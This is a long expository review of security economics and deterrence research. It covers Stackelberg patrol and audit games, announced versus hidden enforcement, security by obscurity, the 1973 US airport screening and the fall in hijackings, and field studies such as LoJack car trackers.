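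Los Angeles International Airport has used a Stackelberg model called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs, and the air marshal service has used one called IRIS to assign marshals to flights. Both models assume that attackers study the security pattern before they strike. But surveillance takes resources, undercover officers are hard to spot, and some attackers will strike without watching first. Korzhyk and colleagues ask whether the defender should plan differently when attackers may not have observed the pattern.

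In one model, a defender with limited guards protects a set of targets, and the attacker picks one to attack. The defender's Stackelberg strategy is her best choice if the attacker observes her strategy before attacking. It is provably also a Nash strategy, which suits an attacker who doesn't observe it, if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. She can then choose her guard schedule without knowing whether the attacker is watching. In simulated games that broke this condition, the Stackelberg strategy was still a Nash strategy in nearly every case. The result failed much more often when the attacker could hit several targets at once, as the hijackers did on 11 September 2001.

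Publicity still makes a difference. In the inspection game, too, the inspector's best rate is about 10 per cent whether or not she announces it, but violations fall to zero only when the violator knows the rate and trusts it. If he never hears about it and guesses that she inspects 5 per cent of the time, he commits the violation.

The attacker in Korzhyk and colleagues' model also has to attack something. Their definition requires that guarding any target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so "stay at home" can't be a target, because a guard would make no difference there. Their theorem can help a defender decide where to put her guards, but it can't show whether the guards persuade anyone to give up.

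### An audit policy written for publication

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the adversary knows the defender's policy, either because he has watched it in operation or because the defender has published it. The main example is a hospital whose employees might look at patients' records without permission. The hospital can't investigate every access, so it chooses the probability of auditing each one and the size of the punishment. The employee then picks the violation that suits him best.

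In this model, the threat of punishment harms the hospital because a climate of fear makes staff less productive. The hospital loses that productivity whether or not it catches anyone, so it has a reason not to threaten the maximum penalty for every offence.

To find the best policy, Blocki and colleagues assume in turn that each record is the employee's preferred target. They calculate the audit probabilities and punishment that are best for the hospital in each case, then choose the best of these solutions. The calculation is hard because the effect of a punishment depends on the chance of an audit, so the two are multiplied together. Their algorithm gets as close to the best answer as the hospital wants in reasonable computing time.

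In the basic version of the model, the employee always violates something, so audits can only steer him towards less damaging violations. Blocki and colleagues mention that adding a dummy target, with a value of zero to everyone, would let him choose not to violate. With that option, the model can show when a public audit policy deters him.

Suppose an employee gains 0.1 from an unaudited look at a record and nothing from an audited one, and the largest possible punishment is 1. The hospital can audit one record. If it chooses at random among five equally tempting records, each has a 20 per cent chance of an audit, and a punishment just above 0.4 deters him. With ten records, the punishment must exceed 0.9. With 20, it would have to exceed 1.9, which the hospital cannot impose, so the audit does not deter him.

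The hospital can publish everything except which record it is auditing this time. Blocki and colleagues borrow this idea from computer security, where a system should remain secure even when attackers know how it works.

*When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) focuses on the decision to offend. Each user decides whether to cheat where he already is, such as by parking without a permit, whereas attackers in most security games choose among locations. In numerical experiments based on parking at Stanford University, better deployment of enforcement officers raised permit earnings by more than $300,000 a year, or 2 per cent. The model leaves out displacement, an omission that is more reasonable for a commuter with one place to park than for a terrorist with many possible targets.

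### Patrols in and out of uniform

Visibility has a drawback for a patrol, because an attacker can wait until the officer has gone. Alpern and Katsikas (2018), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, recall that in the 1970s New York City put a uniformed policeman on every ten-car subway train. At least in the first months, the policemen walked from one end to the other and back. If one period is the time the officer takes to move one car, a mugger in an end car who started as soon as the officer left could have up to 17 periods before the officer returned.

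In one model, the attacker goes to a location, watches for the patroller, and attacks after he has been away for a chosen number of periods. She can see him only when he is at her location. The patroller intercepts the attack if he returns before it ends.

The effect of a uniform depends on the patrol route. For example, if ten guard posts form a ring and an attack lasts five periods, an undercover officer who walks steadily around the ring from a random starting point intercepts half of all attacks. If he wears a uniform, the attacker starts when he leaves the post she is targeting and finishes before he returns, so he intercepts none.

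Random movement helps, but attackers can still learn from seeing where an officer is. Alpern and Katsikas analyse a patrol between a central point and several outlying ones, with an attack that lasts two periods. With two outlying points, the officer's best strategy is to go from the centre to each with a probability of about 29 per cent, otherwise stay at the centre, and return immediately after visiting either point. An attacker at an outlying point who strikes as soon as he leaves it has a 29 per cent chance of being caught. If she waits one more period, he may have gone to the other point, and her risk falls to 17 per cent. An attacker who could not see him and struck at a random moment would face a 37 per cent risk from the same patrol.

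Lin (2020), in *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter*, finds that a defender can sometimes avoid any disadvantage from having its patrols seen. In Lin's model, a base sends patrollers around a perimeter at a limited average rate, and each may detect an attack as he passes. An attacker can watch a spot for as long as he likes before he starts. Lin proves that the highest chance of detection the base can achieve is the same whether or not the attacker can see the patrollers.

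Suppose an attack takes ten minutes, patrollers always notice an attack they pass, and the base can send one patroller every 20 minutes on average. If it sends them exactly 20 minutes apart, an attacker who sees one pass can start at once and finish before the next one arrives. In Lin's solution, the base instead tosses a coin every ten minutes and sends a patroller if it lands heads. Any attack has a 50 per cent chance of meeting a patroller, even if it begins just after another has passed. An attacker who could not see the patrollers would face the same risk.

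The chance of detection depends on how the patrols are randomised. If the base sent out patrollers at completely random times with the same average rate, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, because some attacks would meet several patrollers and others none, and the extra patrollers add nothing once one has caught the attacker.

When the number of patrollers for the day is fixed, an attacker can slightly reduce the risk of detection by counting those who have already passed. Lin gives the example of 40 patrollers in a 12-hour day and a ten-minute attack by someone who can loiter for about an hour. By his method, if patrollers always notice an attack, the attacker's risk of detection is 56 per cent without watching first and at least 52 per cent after watching.

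Lin's result differs from Alpern and Katsikas's because their patrollers can do different things. Lin's base can send another patroller close behind the last, so an attacker who sees one pass learns nothing about when the next will come. A lone officer who has just walked away will probably be some distance off for a while. Lin also assumes that attacks take equally long and are equally easy to detect everywhere on the perimeter, and that no accomplice is watching elsewhere. Hiding the patrol is more valuable when the defender has few officers and their routes are constrained.

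The attacker cannot give up the attack in either patrol model. The models compare the chances of interception, so they leave out the main reason for wearing a uniform, which is that some people will see it and give up. Where Lin's conditions hold, a uniform does not reduce the chance of interception, so any deterrent effect is a gain. For the subway policeman, the defender would have to weigh the muggers the uniform deters against those who use it to time their attacks.

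### Whether to announce the location

A defender who publishes the amount of enforcement must still decide whether to publish its location. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding drivers as a metaphor for students preparing for an exam. He argues that incentives should be concentrated on people who find it hard to do what the rule-maker wants. For students who find learning hard, that means announcing exactly what the test will cover.

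In the speeding version, suppose that police can watch ten miles of a 100-mile road, that speeding is worth 1 per mile to a driver, and that he pays a fine of 20 for each watched mile on which he speeds. Secrecy is better here because the expected fine is 2 per mile if the police hide, so he obeys the limit everywhere. If they announce where they are, he slows down for only those ten miles.

With a fine of 5, the expected fine under secrecy is only 0.5 per mile, so the driver speeds along the whole road. If the ten watched miles are announced, he obeys on those. Hidden enforcement therefore works when the average risk is high enough to deter, and announced enforcement is better when it is not.

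Drivers also differ in how much they gain from speeding. If the fine is 5 and some cautious drivers gain only 0.3 per mile, secrecy makes them obey for all 100 miles but has no effect on bolder drivers. An announcement makes everyone obey for ten miles. Secrecy therefore produces more miles driven within the limit if more than 10 per cent of drivers are cautious.

In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show that intermittent periods of intense surveillance may be the best way for police to minimise crime. One reason is similar to Lazear's. If drivers obey only when the risk of being caught exceeds 10 per cent and the police can manage 6 per cent every day, steady enforcement deters nobody. Concentrating the same policing on half the days raises the risk to 12 per cent on those days, which deters drivers who know that a crackdown is under way. Eeckhout,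 Persico and Todd suggest that the theory could also apply to screening for terrorists.

Slowing drivers down for ten miles is a clear gain because they have no reason to speed more on the other 90. An important weakness of the analogy with terrorism is that a terrorist who needs only one target can read the announcement and attack somewhere else. Announcing where the guards are therefore makes sense against terrorists mainly when an attack on the guarded places would do far more harm than an attack elsewhere.

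### Strategic ambiguity and security by obscurity

*Strategic ambiguity* means telling people that screening exists while hiding where it applies. Suppose five of ten suppliers screen their orders, and each of the five catches 80 per cent of dangerous ones. A buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen faces a 40 per cent risk of detection. If he had a list of the five, he would order from one of the others and face no risk. Makers of custom DNA could use this kind of ambiguity, and hidden car trackers such as LoJack already rely on it.

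By Lazear's reasoning, ambiguity helps only if that 40 per cent exceeds the attacker's limit. A buyer who would lose 9 times what he could gain if caught has a limit of 10 per cent, so he stays away. A buyer with little to lose and a limit of 91 per cent orders anyway, and half the time he chooses a supplier that doesn't screen.

Security specialists have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher system should remain safe even if the enemy stole it. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) argue that this distrust has rested on experience, without a rigorous model or empirical test, and they try to supply the model.

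The players in Park and Park's model are hackers who look for flaws in computer systems. Good hackers report a flaw so the owner can fix it, while bad hackers exploit or sell it. Examining a closed system takes time or effort or carries legal risk, while examining an open one involves none of these. Hackers choose which system to examine, and more skilled hackers are more likely to find a flaw first. Park and Park count a system as more secure if a good hacker is more likely to find a flaw first and a bad hacker is less likely to.

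They assume that bad hackers usually gain more from a flaw, since a criminal can earn a fortune from one while a researcher may get a small reward and some professional credit. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 2 to a good one, and examining the closed system costs 3. No good hacker will examine it, because he would lose even if he were certain to find the flaw. Only a bad hacker could therefore find the flaw there, and he will look for it if his chance of finding it first is at least 30 percentage points higher than on the open system, where he has more rivals.

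In the version with two hackers and two systems, Park and Park prove that the hacker who finds a flaw is more likely to be bad on the closed system, provided that a flaw is worth at least twice as much to a bad hacker as it costs to examine the system. If examination costs more than that, it may not be worthwhile for either hacker to look, so obscurity can protect a system if it makes examination expensive enough.

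When there are few hackers, a closed system might also be safe because nobody happens to look at it. Park and Park show that this advantage fades as the number of hackers grows. With enough hackers, closing a system lowers the overall chance that a good hacker finds its flaw first, and raises the overall chance that a bad one does if bad hackers are sufficiently over-represented among those with the most to gain. They argue that the numbers needed are realistic, because if five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1 per cent.

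Hackers in the model can choose to examine nothing, but none does, because the open system is free to examine and offers some chance of a reward. Obscurity can therefore divert a bad hacker to another system but can't make him give up hacking. The result requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free, and it may not hold if everyone faces even a small cost.

Park and Park's result does not generally conflict with strategic ambiguity, because they consider secrecy about how a system works, whereas strategic ambiguity hides where the defender uses it. Outsiders who study a design may find flaws that the owner can repair, but discovering which flights carry an air marshal today does not make aviation safer. The air marshal service can also change tomorrow's assignments, while a flaw in a scanner remains until someone fixes it. A defender can follow both pieces of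 advice, as the hospital does when it publishes its audit rules but not which record it will audit next.

They do conflict when the hidden gap is permanent. If the same five suppliers never screen, their identity is a lasting weakness. Secrecy may deter casual buyers, but determined ones have the strongest reason to pay for trial orders or inside information. Publishing the list could pressure the five to start screening, but it would direct attackers to them until they did. Park and Park's argument supports disclosure if the suppliers would close the gap quickly, and is much weaker if they would take years or refuse.

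Their argument is also harder to apply to physical checks. A member of the public who tests an airport by carrying a mock bomb through it risks arrest, which will discourage a well-meaning researcher more than a committed terrorist. Publishing the scanner's design would not remove that risk. Park and Park's idea of openness includes promising not to sue good-faith researchers and paying them for what they find. An airport could similarly authorise outside testers, which would make searching for flaws less risky for them without making it less risky for terrorists.

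## Aircraft hijackings before and after passenger screening

From 5 January 1973, American airports had to check every airline passenger electronically for weapons and inspect everything carried on board. Hijackings of American airliners, which had averaged about 25 a year over the previous five years, then almost stopped. This visible check began on a known date, so researchers could count the attacks before and after it, whereas the models of deterrence rest on guesses about how attackers respond to risk.

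### The hijacking wave

On 1 May 1961 a hijacker diverted a flight between Miami and Key West to Cuba, the first such hijacking of an American airliner. The economist Landes's 1978 paper, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counts seven more by the end of 1967, 124 from 1968 to 1972, one in 1973 and ten from 1974 to 1976. These figures include failed attempts but exclude small private aircraft.

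*Skyjacking Crime Control Models* (Minor, 1975) gives yearly totals from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that are somewhat higher than Landes's.

| Year | Attempts on US aircraft | Successful | Success rate | Changes that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 22 | 18 | 82% | Free trips to Cuba for exiles who want to return |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 | 83% | Airlines start to screen passengers who fit a profile |
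| 1970 | 27 | 18 | 67% | New air marshal force; Cuba makes hijacking a crime |
| 1971 | 27 | 12 | 44% | More weapon detectors; most marshals move to ground duty |
| 1972 | 31 | 10 | 32% | FAA orders tighter screening |
| 1973 | 2 | 1 | 50% | Screening of all passengers; police at checkpoints; treaty with Cuba |
| 1974 | 7 | 3 | 43% | – |

*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) uses the FAA's definition of success, which is that the hijacker reaches his destination or parachutes out, and is not arrested or killed on landing. The hijacking still counts as a success if the police catch him later.

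The first screening was light because the airlines wanted it that way. According to Koerner's *The Skies Belong to Us* (2013), the airlines had the political influence to block anything that might inconvenience customers, so the FAA's 1969 task force needed measures that most travellers would not notice. The task force produced a profile of about a dozen characteristics, and three airlines used a metal detector on passengers who matched it. The FAA tried to keep the profile secret, but Landes was able to list some of the characteristics from published sources: being a man between 15 and 55, having a one-way ticket and paying in cash.

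In February 1970 a hijacker seized an Eastern Air Lines plane at Newark while this system was in use. According to Minor, the FAA then conceded that the system was "primarily a deterrent." The yearly totals give that claim little support. Attempts fell by a third between 1969 and 1970 but then stayed at about 30 a year, even though the success rate more than halved.

The hijackers of 1972 had different aims from those of 1969, which makes the comparison less clear. The share of offenders trying to reach Cuba fell from 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972, partly because returning hijackers had described how Cuba treated them. Other hijackers now wanted money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an airline and parachuted out of the plane, and nobody has found him. Landes counts 17 later attempts to combine a ransom with a parachute, all of which failed.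 Cooper's example may therefore have encouraged attempts even as better security was reducing them.

### How many hijackings screening prevented

Landes applied Becker's economic model of crime to this record. He estimated how the number of hijackings in each quarter varied with the chance of capture within a year, the chance that a captured hijacker would go to prison, and the length of the sentence. Because more hijackings might also lead to better policing, he used earlier values of these variables to predict later hijackings.

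About half of the quarters had no hijackings, and so no arrest rate to measure. Landes filled the gaps with predictions from a separate regression, based on factors such as the hijackers' age and the security measures in force. As a check, he also analysed the number of days and the number of flights between hijackings. Higher arrest rates were associated with fewer hijackings in all three analyses.

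To estimate the effect of screening, Landes fitted his equations to data ending in 1972 and projected hijackings through the third quarter of 1976, assuming that universal screening never began and the arrest rate stayed at its 1972 level. According to his summary, the projections were 41 to 67 higher than the 11 hijackings that occurred. The article's detailed estimates of this difference go no higher than 60, and neither does the figure he used to calculate the cost per hijacking prevented.

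Without screening, his equations predict 41 to 60 more hijackings, for a total of 52 to 71, or 3.5 to 4.7 a quarter. That is still considerably lower than the actual rate of 6.2 a quarter from 1968 to 1972.

The projection's starting point is also in some doubt, because Landes gives the arrest rate for 1972 as 60 per cent in his introduction and 81 per cent in the projection. Using the lower figure would have raised the projected number of hijackings and made screening look more effective.

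Landes divides the prevented hijackings into two parts. He attributes one to ex ante deterrence, which comes from the risk of getting caught at the checkpoint, and the other to ex post deterrence, which comes from the risk of getting caught during or after the hijacking. Screening can contribute to ex post deterrence too, because the crew can reason that a man who claims to have a bomb after walking through a metal detector is probably bluffing.

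On most of his estimates, about 55 per cent of the reduction was ex ante. He calculated this part as whatever the later rise in arrests could not explain, without observing the risk at the checkpoint. It therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed in 1973 and was missing from his equations.

Landes estimated the net cost of screening at $194 million over the period, excluding passengers' time. If screening prevented all 41 to 60 hijackings, it cost between $3.2 million and $4.7 million per hijacking prevented. If the treaty with Cuba produced all the ex post deterrence, that figure rises to as much as $9.25 million, which implies that screening prevented as few as 21 hijackings.

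Landes also looked at whether mentally ill hijackers ignored the new risks. Courts sent 15 of 60 captured offenders to mental institutions before 1973 and two of 12 afterwards. If the mentally ill had been harder to deter, their share should have risen. He concludes that they responded like everyone else, but 12 people are too few to show this convincingly.

### Other reasons for the fall

Many people at the time thought hijacking was a craze that would have ended anyway. Hijackings of foreign aircraft also rose and then fell, with 19 from 1961 to 1967, 174 from 1968 to 1972 and 56 after that. The yearly average fell by about 57 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for American airliners.

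Landes tested the idea by using the number of foreign hijackings as a measure of how fashionable the crime was. When he added it to his equations for the United States, the estimated effects of the arrest rate and of sentences hardly changed. Halving the number of foreign hijackings in 1968–1972 would have reduced American hijackings by 19 to 23. Raising the arrest rate from its average of 45 per cent to 80 per cent would have reduced them by 68 to 78.

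He then ran the test in reverse. If American arrest rates and sentences had only happened to rise as the craze faded, they should also have predicted foreign hijackings, but they did not. This result is also evidence against displacement abroad, because hijackings of foreign aircraft did not rise significantly as the risks in the United States increased.

The test is persuasive evidence against a worldwide craze but weaker evidence against an American one. Dugan and colleagues summarise a 1986 study by Robert Holden, which found that American hijackers copied successful American hijackings but not foreign ones. Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for transport led to 0.75 further attempts on average, and each successful extortion to two. Foreign hijackings would therefore be a poor measure of the American craze.

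Security still matters with this kind of imitation, because people copied the successful hijackings. A measure that makes hijackings fail also removes the examples that inspire new ones, so it can reduce attempts even if potential hijackers don't carefully estimate the risk.

Other deterrents grew stronger in the early 1970s. The treaty of February 1973 committed the United States and Cuba to punish or extradite hijackers, although by then only a quarter of them were heading for Cuba. Prison sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Nobody had killed a hijacker during an attempt before the third quarter of 1971, but seven of the next 68 died. Manufacturers or airlines changed the planes that Cooper's imitators had used so that their rear doors would not open in flight. Landes thought that by the end of 1972 the prospects for parachuting extortionists were already bad enough to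 stop further attempts.

His equations include only some of these changes. There were still 31 attempts in 1972, so the changes made before then had not ended the wave, and the sudden drop in 1973 points to something that began around January. But police officers began guarding the checkpoints within weeks of the new searches, and the Cuban treaty came at almost the same time. Yearly or quarterly counts cannot separate the effects of the searches, the police, and the treaty.

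### A checkpoint that worked

The fall in hijackings reflects interceptions as well as deterrence. Dugan and colleagues explain that the FAA's list covers only hijackers who had got past the security gates. If guards found a pistol on a would-be hijacker at the checkpoint, he would not appear on the list, and the count would fall just as if he had stayed at home.

Landes attributes the drop in hijackings to deterrence, while Minor attributes it to prevention, meaning an obstacle that makes a crime difficult or impossible whatever the offender intends. Minor argues that American policy had moved from threatening hijackers to keeping their weapons off the plane. Checkpoint arrest records could help settle which explanation is right, but only if officers knew which armed passengers had planned a hijacking.

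The more important limit on this evidence is that the authorities caught every hijacker in Landes's data after 5 January 1973. The data therefore bear directly on effective screening backed by near-certain arrest, but only indirectly on screening that rarely catches anyone. Under the expected-utility rule, a risk of capture close to 100 per cent will deter almost anyone who minds getting caught. The drop in hijackings in 1973 does not show how many of the same people a risk of 5 or 10 per cent would have deterred.

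Eleven arrests in eleven hijackings are statistically compatible with a true arrest rate as low as 76 per cent. They also do not measure how often the checkpoint found a weapon, because the hijackers counted were people it had failed to stop.

The system used from late 1969 to 1972 was closer to a weak check, since most passengers were not screened and hijackers often got through. But the FAA had designed it to be inconspicuous, and few travellers noticed it. The United States then moved to a much stronger check that every traveller saw. It never had a weak check that was conspicuous to everyone, so its experience cannot show whether visible screening can deter hijackers it rarely catches.

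In Landes's equations for the years before 1973, hijackings were more common when fewer hijackers had recently been caught, which suggests that potential hijackers judged the risk by what had happened to others. If so, a weak check would not keep a reputation for strong security for long once hijackers began getting through.

### Terrorists and other hijackers

Most of the hijackers in Landes's data wanted transport or money. To find out whether terrorists responded the same way, Dugan and colleagues compiled a list of 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003. They had detailed information on 828, all before 1986, and used 826 in their main analysis.

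The study used a hazard model, which estimates how quickly one event follows another. The data for each hijacking included the number of days until the next one, the security measures in force, the hijacker's purpose and the success of recent attempts. A negative coefficient for a security measure means the next hijacking tends to come later when that measure is in force. If the coefficient is b, the measure multiplies the rate of new hijackings by eᵇ.

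The metal detectors, the police at checkpoints and the Cuban treaty all came within about six weeks of each other, so Dugan and colleagues treated them as one measure. The estimated effects of this combined measure follow, with percentages calculated from the coefficients.

| Hijackings | Number | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −0.949 (0.166) | −61% |
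| From US airports | 265 | −1.598 (0.371) | −80% |
| From other airports | 556 | −0.653 (0.204) | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −0.967 (0.434) | −62% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −0.644 (0.410) | −47% |
| Non-terrorist | 700 | −0.996 (0.184) | −63% |

Every result except the one for terrorists was statistically significant. Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced non-terrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones, which is a stronger conclusion than the data justify. There were only 123 terrorist cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on terrorist hijackings runs from a 76 per cent fall to a 17 per cent rise. They also report that the difference between the terrorist and non-terrorist coefficients is small relative to its uncertainty (z = 0.78, where significance would require about 1.6 even on their one-sided test), and they call the support for their hypothesis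 weak.

Terrorists may have seemed harder to deter because most of them boarded at foreign airports that had not yet introduced the new measures. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States. Dugan and colleagues had no data on when other countries introduced measures, so they dated the change to February 1973 everywhere, although many foreign airports installed detectors later. The terrorist coefficient is almost identical to the one for all hijackings from foreign airports.

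Classifying hijackers as terrorists adds further uncertainty. Dugan and colleagues counted a hijacking as terrorist if it used or threatened illegal violence to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear. Two research assistants independently used terrorism databases to identify these cases. Their choices had a correlation of 0.91, so the coding was fairly consistent, and the team then resolved the disagreements. However, motives overlapped. In November 1972 three hijackers, identified in the data as Black Panthers, made political demands, asked for $2 million and flew to Havana, so they count as terrorists, extortionists and travellers to Cuba. Nearly half of all cases fitted none of these categories, and a terrorist who made no recorded demand would be counted as a non-terrorist.

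An updated version of the data also has few American cases. In *A Situational Model for Distinguishing Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Aerial Hijackings, 1948–2007*, Fahey, LaFree and colleagues (2011) classified 122 of 1,019 hijackings as terrorist. Nine of those 122 began in the United States, in a period that includes 11 September 2001. They also found that terrorists tended to be better equipped. Terrorists carried out 34 per cent of hijackings by five or more people but only 4 per cent of those by one person. A group with several members and weapons may have a better chance of getting past a checkpoint, which would make it harder to deter even if it weighed the risks like anyone else.

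Dugan and colleagues also examined the tighter screening that the FAA ordered in January 1972. The rule applied only to flights from American airports, but they estimate that the rate of hijackings roughly doubled there and fell by about 40 per cent elsewhere. The rule is unlikely to have caused that pattern. Cooper's imitators are a more likely cause of the American rise, so the model's estimate of a policy's effect can include the effects of other events around the same date. Compared with the period just before the January 1972 order, the rate from American airports after February 1973 was down by about 60 per cent, not 80.

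Dugan and colleagues suggest that the 1973 measures worked better than those from 1972 because hijackers could see them. A metal detector and a police officer are more noticeable than a stricter rule for airline staff, but the new checks also covered every passenger and were probably better at finding guns. Dugan and colleagues had no information on what hijackers believed, so they could not separate the effect of visibility from that of better detection.

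### Whether terrorists switched to other attacks

A hijacker who wanted a free trip to Cuba had few other ways to get one, but a terrorist group that wanted hostages or publicity had many alternatives to hijacking. In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, the economist Walter Enders compares such groups to firms, saying that when one type of attack requires more resources, they do more of another.

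Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to estimate the effects of six policies. Their model allowed the number of each type of attack to depend on recent numbers of the other types. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings increased.

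Enders and Sandler found a fall in hijackings in data limited to terrorists, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that security measures had no effect on terrorist hijackers. However, their list of transnational attacks may not match the cases that Dugan and colleagues coded as terrorist. If the detectors caused both the fall in hijackings and the rise in other attacks, terrorists responded to screening by changing their methods.

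Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors the most successful of four policies, ahead of better embassy security, tougher American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya. Metal detectors look less successful once other attacks are included. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with moderately rigorous evaluations.

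CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime prevention, summarises the results for airports. Across five studies, increased airport security was associated with about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant.

That near balance is less informative than it seems. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are not independent tests. Counting events also gives an assassination the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner. And other forms of terrorism may have grown after 1973 for reasons unrelated to airports. If so, some of the attacks attributed to the detectors would have happened anyway.

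Following the same groups over time is a better way to look for displacement. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They looked for both displacement and its opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which a security measure reduces attacks it was not designed to stop. For example, a group that gives up hijacking might lose members or confidence and carry out fewer attacks of every kind.

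Hsu and Apel found a mixture of displacement, where attackers switch to other attacks, and diffusion, where other attacks also decline, across types of attack, targets and weapons. This is evidence against the view that blocking one attack always produces another, but it does not show that displacement was small. Their source, the Global Terrorism Database, begins in 1970, so it covers at most three years of attacks before the American screening rule to compare with later ones.

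Hsu's other work is more favourable to security measures. In his dissertation, *Unstoppable?* (2011), he examined three measures designed to block particular kinds of terrorist attack and found that they worked, in most cases without displacement. In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (2018), Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall tested whether tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad, and found no evidence that it had. However, the database lists only attacks that somebody began, so it would leave out a group that switched to a foreign target and was arrested while planning.

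## Field studies of visible and hidden enforcement against ordinary offenders

Hijackings are rare, and the main measures against them began at almost the same time in 1973. Car theft, drink-driving and tax evasion happen far more often, so researchers can compare streets, cars or people that face different enforcement. In some studies they assigned the enforcement at random.

### Certainty, severity and what offenders believe

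In *Deterrence*, a 2017 review of this research, the criminologist Nagin concludes that certainty, meaning the chance that police catch the offender, deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the chances of prosecution, conviction or sentencing.

Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In California, people who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence had arrest rates only about 20 per cent lower than similar people who did not. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and young people in Florida barely changed their behaviour at 18, when adult courts took over their cases. But the threat of a short and nearly certain spell in jail was very effective at getting people to pay overdue fines. A penalty has to be unpleasant to deter people,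 but making an already long sentence longer adds little deterrence.

One reason may be that arrest itself causes much of the loss, because the offender loses his standing with friends, family and employers whatever the court decides. Suppose that B, his gain from the crime, is 10, that preparation is free, and that L, his loss if caught, is 90, of which 80 comes from the arrest and 10 from the sentence. Under the expected-utility rule, he offends if he thinks the risk of being caught is below 10 per cent. Doubling the sentence lowers that limit only to about 9 per cent, so he still offends if he perceives a risk of 6 per cent, but doubling the perceived risk to 12 per cent stops him. A check that turns people away without an arrest or a record imposes none of these losses.

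Nagin distinguishes between police as apprehension agents, who arrest people after a crime, and police as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages would-be offenders. He thinks police deter crime mostly as sentinels. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In a randomised American experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime spots, and calls about crime there fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Seven of nine evaluations of this approach found significant reductions, with no sign that much crime moved to the surrounding streets.

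A sentinel, such as a guard or police officer whose presence deters crime, makes no arrests when the deterrence succeeds. Nagin therefore rejects arrests per reported crime as a measure of the risk that deterred people faced. If robbers avoid every jeweller with a guard at the door, the arrest rate for robbing jewellers describes only the unguarded shops. Air marshals and airport screeners could likewise claim that they catch no one because they deter attackers. A thief who breaks into a car in front of a policeman will probably be caught, so a sentinel can be a strong check on crime without catching anyone.

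Nagin also cites surveys in which people who think punishment is more likely report less offending, or less intention to offend. NSI likewise ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

*Arrested Development*, a critique of reviews by Nagin and a co-author, lists several studies that looked for a link between actual and perceived risk, and none found one. Ordinary citizens know the legal penalties fairly well but are poor at estimating the chance of getting caught. Young people and offenders give better estimates when researchers ask them about common offences such as drug use. People who offend and escape arrest tend to lower their estimates.

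These findings suggest that a weak check is more likely to deter people who have never offended, because they have little idea how weak it is, than practised offenders. It is puzzling that police presence deters crime when surveys find no link between local enforcement and local beliefs about it. A likely explanation is that a thief reacts to an officer he can see but knows nothing about the city's arrest rate. Visible enforcement could then deter crime where the police are present without giving them a wider reputation for catching offenders.

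### A hidden tracker and a publicised one

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. After the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on remotely, and police can follow its signal, even into a building or a shipping container. In the United States, nothing on the outside of the car showed whether it had one.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied car theft as LoJack, a hidden tracker, spread from Massachusetts in 1986 to 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Thieves can't tell which cars have the tracker, so it doesn't steer them away from those cars in particular. Any fall in thefts would therefore benefit every car owner in the area, including the great majority who had not bought LoJack.

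Thefts fell sharply in central cities and less in the rest of each state. According to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the theft rate dropped by 50 per cent in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35 per cent in Newark and by almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These figures only compare rates before and after LoJack's arrival, so other things may have contributed. But Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, which is evidence against a general fall in crime as the explanation.

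Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year. If thieves take one car in 30 each year, three cars would account for only a tenth of a theft a year, so nearly all of the prevented thefts must have been of other people's cars. They put the benefit to society of an extra tracker in a high-crime area at fifteen times its cost.

So few trackers could have such a large effect partly because car thieves steal repeatedly. Suppose that 2 per cent of cars have a tracker and that stealing one of them always leads to an arrest. Someone who steals a single car runs a 2 per cent risk, but a professional who steals 50 has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one tracked car (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A workshop that strips stolen cars for parts runs the same 2 per cent risk with every car it accepts, and one signal can expose the whole business.

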